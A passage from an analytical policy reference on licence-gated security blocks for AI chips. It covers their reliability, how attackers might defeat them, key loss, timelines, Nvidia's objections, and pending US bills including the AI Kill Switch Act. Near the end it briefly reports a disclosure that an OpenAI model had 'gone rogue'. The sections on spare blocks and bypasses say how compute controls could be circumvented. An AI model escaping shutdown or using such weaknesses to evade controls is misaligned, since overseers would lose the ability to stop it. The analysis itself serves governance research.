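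International agreements could use the blocks and the guarantee processor together. The processor would report what the chip had done, and the authoriser would renew the blocks' licences only if the reports were satisfactory. Petrie and Aarne suggest tying renewal to evidence in the same way for firmware licences. Someone who stole a guarantee processor's key could sign false reports, but the blocks would still limit how much the chip could do with each licence. Using both mechanisms would cost more than using either alone, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

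The table lists the claims each arrangement could support, assuming the hardware is intact and the keys are safe. The judgements are our own.

| Claim | Embedded blocks (main design) | Guarantee processor | Existing counters | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These chips did no more work in total than their licences allowed | Yes | Yes, if it enforces licences | Only if the firmware is genuine | Inspections for tampering |
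| This chip stayed under its own limit | Only if licences are tied to block IDs | Yes | Only if the firmware is genuine | Inspection of the chip |
| This chip did a stated amount of work | No | Yes | Only if the firmware is genuine | Power records |
| This model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train | Only if all the licences the developer could obtain allow less than that | Yes, if every chip involved issues receipts | No | History of any earlier models, and checks for outside computing |
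| This work was serving customers, not training | No | Partly, from the instructions and data | No, though the readings may give hints | Job logs, code and re-runs of sample jobs |
| No large run took place on registered chips | Only if the licences issued could not cover one | Yes, if every registered chip has one | Only with genuine firmware and complete job logs | A complete registry, with inspections |
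| No large run took place anywhere | No | No | No | Tracking of chip production, and searches for hidden sites |
| This model is not dangerous | No | No, though it could sign test results | No | Tests that the developer cannot game |

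## What it would take to build and deploy the blocks

Requiring every security block on a chip to work makes the chip hard to unlock, but it also means that one failed block disables the chip. If each of n blocks independently has a probability q of failing during the chip's life, the chip survives with probability (1 − q)^n. To lose no more than 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks each, q must be at most about one in a million. If chips stay in service for five years, a block that failed at that rate would last five million years on average. Figures in this section without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

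Even a 1% loss is noticeable at a large site, because a site with 10,000 chips would lose one about every 18 days. If q were one in 100,000, it would lose one about every two days. When many chips train a model together, a single failure usually interrupts all of them, and the developers have to restart from a saved copy.

Factory defects could use up the whole 1%. 10,000 blocks cover about 10 mm² of an H100 by the fuller size estimate. Assuming one defect per 10 cm² of silicon, about 1% of chips would have a defect inside a block. Testing would catch most of these before sale, so owners would mainly face failures that develop later.

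### False halts

A false halt happens when a block stops its gated logic even though the owner has followed all the rules. Some false halts are permanent, such as those caused by a worn-out transistor or a broken wire. Others last only until the next licence arrives, such as those caused by a stray particle that flips a bit in the usage allowance. In a 48-bit allowance at 2 GHz, a flip in any of the lowest 24 bits changes the remaining time by less than 5 milliseconds, but a flip in the highest bit could erase most of it.

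The defences against attackers make false halts more likely. Fault detectors can raise false alarms, and the spare counters that Petrie suggests can also cause false halts. If a block uses the lowest of three counters, an attacker has to alter all three, but a fault in any one of them can halt the chip. If the block uses a majority vote instead, a single faulty counter won't halt the chip, but an attacker has to alter only two.

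The formula does not cover mistakes that all the blocks share. If a design error made the allowance wrap around to zero, every chip of that model could halt, and the only remedy would be to replace them all.

Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects designers to manage this with the methods they already use for other ready-made circuits. Those methods should work well for finding design errors. They work less well for random failures, because a common remedy is to build in spares, and a spare security block, unlike a spare memory row, may help a thief.

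### What spare blocks would cost

The table shows how reliable each block must be for the manufacturer to lose no more than 1% of chips, if a chip can run with a few of its 10,000 blocks locked. The last column gives an attacker's chance of unlocking a chip if they fail on one block in 1,000, assuming that each failure leaves that block locked but does no other damage.

| Blocks that may stay locked | Highest acceptable failure rate per block | Attacker's chance of unlocking the chip |
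|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 1 in 67,000 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 5,600 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 in 2,100 | 58% |

The first spare is worth adding because it lets blocks fail 15 times as often while raising the attacker's chance only tenfold, to a level that is still very low. Five spares let blocks fail almost 180 times as often but raise the attacker's chance about 1,500-fold. A designer would probably want one or two spares.

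When data has to pass through every block in turn, one locked block stops everything, so tolerating faulty blocks requires a way around them. The factory could burn a fuse that permanently bypasses a faulty block. But every block would then need a bypass, which an attacker would want to use, and fuses burnt at the factory would not help with blocks that fail later.

Pairing the blocks would also protect against later failures. If two blocks control each piece of gated logic and either can keep it running, a chip with 10,000 pairs can tolerate a failure rate of one in 1,000 per block. Pairing would double the area the blocks take up and give an attacker two chances at each pair. An attacker who fails on one block in 1,000 would unlock 99% of chips, unless failed attempts also damaged the working logic.

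### Lost keys and outages

If the authoriser loses its signing key, the chips that depend on it stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups, using hardware security modules, and strictly controlling physical access at every site that stores the keys. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if a key were lost or stolen.

Using several algorithms on each chip increases the risk of losing the chip. If a chip needs four kinds of block, and each kind's key has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing the chip is almost 4%.

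An authoriser also cannot prepare for its own closure by leaving signed licences with a trusted third party, because each licence must match a fresh nonce. The third party would need the signing key itself, or enough shares of it to sign. Any law that created an authoriser would therefore have to specify who takes over its keys if it closes.

To handle network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency delivery by other means. These remedies suit a single site with a broken connection. A failure at the authoriser would be worse, because every chip in the world would start using up its reserve at the same time. With three-day reserves, the authoriser would have three days to recover, but any chip that restarted in the meantime would stop at once. Quorum signing helps if the signers use separate systems. For example, if signatures from any three of five organisations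 are enough, two can be offline without stopping any chips.

### From specification to production

Petrie's design uses only standard circuit components, so existing factories could make the blocks. The work would begin with a detailed specification, which would have to settle matters Petrie leaves open, including whether the allowance has a cap, what halted logic does with its data, and how many blocks may fail. Engineers would then write the block in circuit code.

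Chip companies routinely buy ready-made circuits from outside suppliers, and Petrie argues that adding security blocks would be standard procedure. But a purchased circuit such as a memory controller has its own place on the die, while thousands of security blocks have to fit among the working circuits. Petrie accepts that this could complicate the physical design, even though the blocks take up little area.

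Designers would have to work on layout and timing together, rerunning the timing analysis whenever something moved. A late change to an unrelated part of the chip could also open an unguarded route, so they would have to repeat the route check on the final layout.

Verification means checking that the circuit does what the specification requires. Engineers could simulate the block and try to prove mathematically that its gated logic never runs when the allowance is zero. Such a proof is realistic because the control logic is small. Proving that no route across an entire accelerator bypasses the blocks would be much harder.

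Engineers would need test chips to measure what simulation cannot. To show with 95% confidence that q, the chance that a block fails during its working life, is no higher than one in a million, they would have to test three million blocks for a full working life without a single failure. That would take 300 chips with 10,000 blocks each. The engineers could not wait five years for the result, so they would age the chips faster with heat and higher voltages, which adds some uncertainty.

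The same chips would allow the first realistic attacks on the blocks. CNAS recommends a government red-teaming programme, in which friendly experts try to break the hardware, along with rewards for finding flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of AI chips already on sale.

The authoriser would have to generate its keys before the factory makes the masks, because the public key is part of the circuit. It would also have to give the factory genuine licences for testing finished chips, because the gated logic does not run without them.

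### How long it might take

The best-known published estimate is still CNAS's from 2024, which put the remaining hardware security work at 18 months to four years of effort by leading firms. That estimate is for a single hardened security module, and chips already had many of its features. Embedded blocks would change the layout of the whole chip, so they might well take longer. Petrie's 2025 paper gives no schedule, noting only that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones.

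If work began in January 2027 and took as long as CNAS estimated, the design would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031. Suppose every new chip then had blocks, and sales of computing power kept growing at the rate Epoch AI reports. Chips with blocks would then hold about 94% of the world's AI computing power three years later, between mid-2031 and early 2034. These dates leave out the time between finishing a design and selling the first chips.

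CNAS suggests that governments could require on-chip mechanisms early and leave them unused until needed. This would suit a module that firmware can switch on, but not Petrie's blocks, because their allowance is zero at power-on and the licensing service therefore has to work from the day the first chip is sold. Designers could add a setting that left all the blocks open until somebody activated them, but an attacker could then try to keep that one setting from changing.

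### Nvidia's objections

No company can add the blocks to another company's chip, so Petrie's plan needs the cooperation of the leading accelerator designers. Nvidia, the largest, rejected the general idea in August 2025. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It said its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and argued that deliberately adding a weakness would reduce trust in American technology.

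Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption but let the government obtain the keys through an escrow system. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

CNAS argued in 2024 that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and that operating licences belong mainly on data-centre chips. Petrie's blocks fit that description because their design could be public, the owner would handle every request, and the authoriser's key would not decrypt anybody's data. The blocks therefore avoid the main privacy problem of the Clipper chip.

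Nvidia's concern about reliability is harder to answer. Someone who destroyed the authoriser's keys, or took its service offline for long enough, could stop a great many chips. The comparison to a parking brake controlled by the dealer understates this risk, because the blocks would stop chips whenever the authoriser stopped responding, even if nobody had chosen to stop them. Limiting the blocks to data centres would protect a medical scanner with its own processor, but not a hospital service that runs in the cloud.

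Nvidia has since become more willing to help track its chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive described software called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling (Huang, 2026). He also promised to obey the law, without endorsing off-switches, writing that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully".

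The industry's public and private views of what is feasible may also differ. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the bill that would impose them and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. Even if his account is accurate, it concerns location checks, which need far less new hardware than Petrie's blocks.

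### One state's power over another's chips

Export controls let the United States refuse to sell more chips to a country. Embedded blocks would also let whoever controls the licences stop chips the country has already bought from working. A foreign government might reasonably prefer slower chips without blocks, and a rival manufacturer could advertise that its chips don't have them.

Milder measures have already met resistance. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported that China objected to a package of three American bills, one of which would require location checks on exported chips. In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that these checks could make chips less secure and expose allied countries too.

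Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. Whether this reassures a government depends on how many signatures are required. If the United States and China are the only signatories and both must sign, either can switch off the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if one signature is enough, neither can stop the other. Adding a neutral third party and requiring two of the three signatures is better, because neither rival can then stop the other's chips alone. But the neutral party could still side with one against the other, so both governments have to trust it.

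With more signatories, it takes a larger group to cut off a government's access. If a licence needs three of five signatures, any three members can block it by refusing to sign, and any three can also license a government that is breaking the agreement. Such a rule makes misuse by one state harder, but it cannot both guarantee every member continued use of its own chips and let the others enforce the agreement against it.

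The arrangement would also have to apply to both sides' chips, because if only exported chips had blocks, foreign buyers could lose their computing power while American companies kept theirs. Before accepting a shared authoriser, a buyer would want proof that the blocks contain the shared public key and no second key belonging to the manufacturer's government.

According to CNAS, one diplomatic advantage is that a small group of allied countries controls the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. It names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as especially important partners for the United States. Agreement among these countries could put blocks into nearly all new frontier chips, but it would not persuade buyers to trust whoever controls the licences.

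### The law in December 2026

No American law requires anything like Petrie's blocks. The Chip Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act come closest, but neither bill had become law by 5 December 2026. Their published texts do not require counting a chip's operations.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, addresses chip smuggling. A detailed version appears in the US House of Representatives' *AMENDMENT TO RULES COMM. PRINT 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination.

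The amendment allows mechanisms other than circuits, including inspections at the buyer's site, signed assurances from a trusted company, and "ping-based" location checks. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away.

The amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The amendment also does not order location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. These clauses do not forbid a manufacturer from adding an off-switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one later.

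One part of the amendment could still help Petrie's proposal. The Commerce Department would have to study, within two years of enactment, ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", including their effect on performance, any new vulnerabilities and the cost of defeating them at scale. That cost is the most important missing figure for embedded blocks. The department could require improved mechanisms up to two years after the study, or late 2030 if the bill passed in December 2026 and the study took the full two years. The clause on kill switches would also apply to these mechanisms.

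The amendment also calls for the department to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. This resembles CNAS's proposed "advance export market commitments", in which the government promises chip companies access to certain markets if they build in agreed features. It would give companies a commercial reason to develop such features without public money.

The bill became much more likely to pass in late 2026. On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures that might be included in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach all three, including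 the Chip Security Act. Congress was expected to release the final text within days. The article still describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, but the wording could differ from Huizenga's amendment.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would regulate the companies that run AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could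 order them to do so, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware, and the department would have to consider rules for throttling the computing power allocated to a system. But the bill places no duties on chip designers, and a company could comply using ordinary data-centre software. Petrie's blocks would also be a poor way to carry out a shutdown order, which the company must obey "as soon as practicable", because a chip can keep running until it has used up its allowance.
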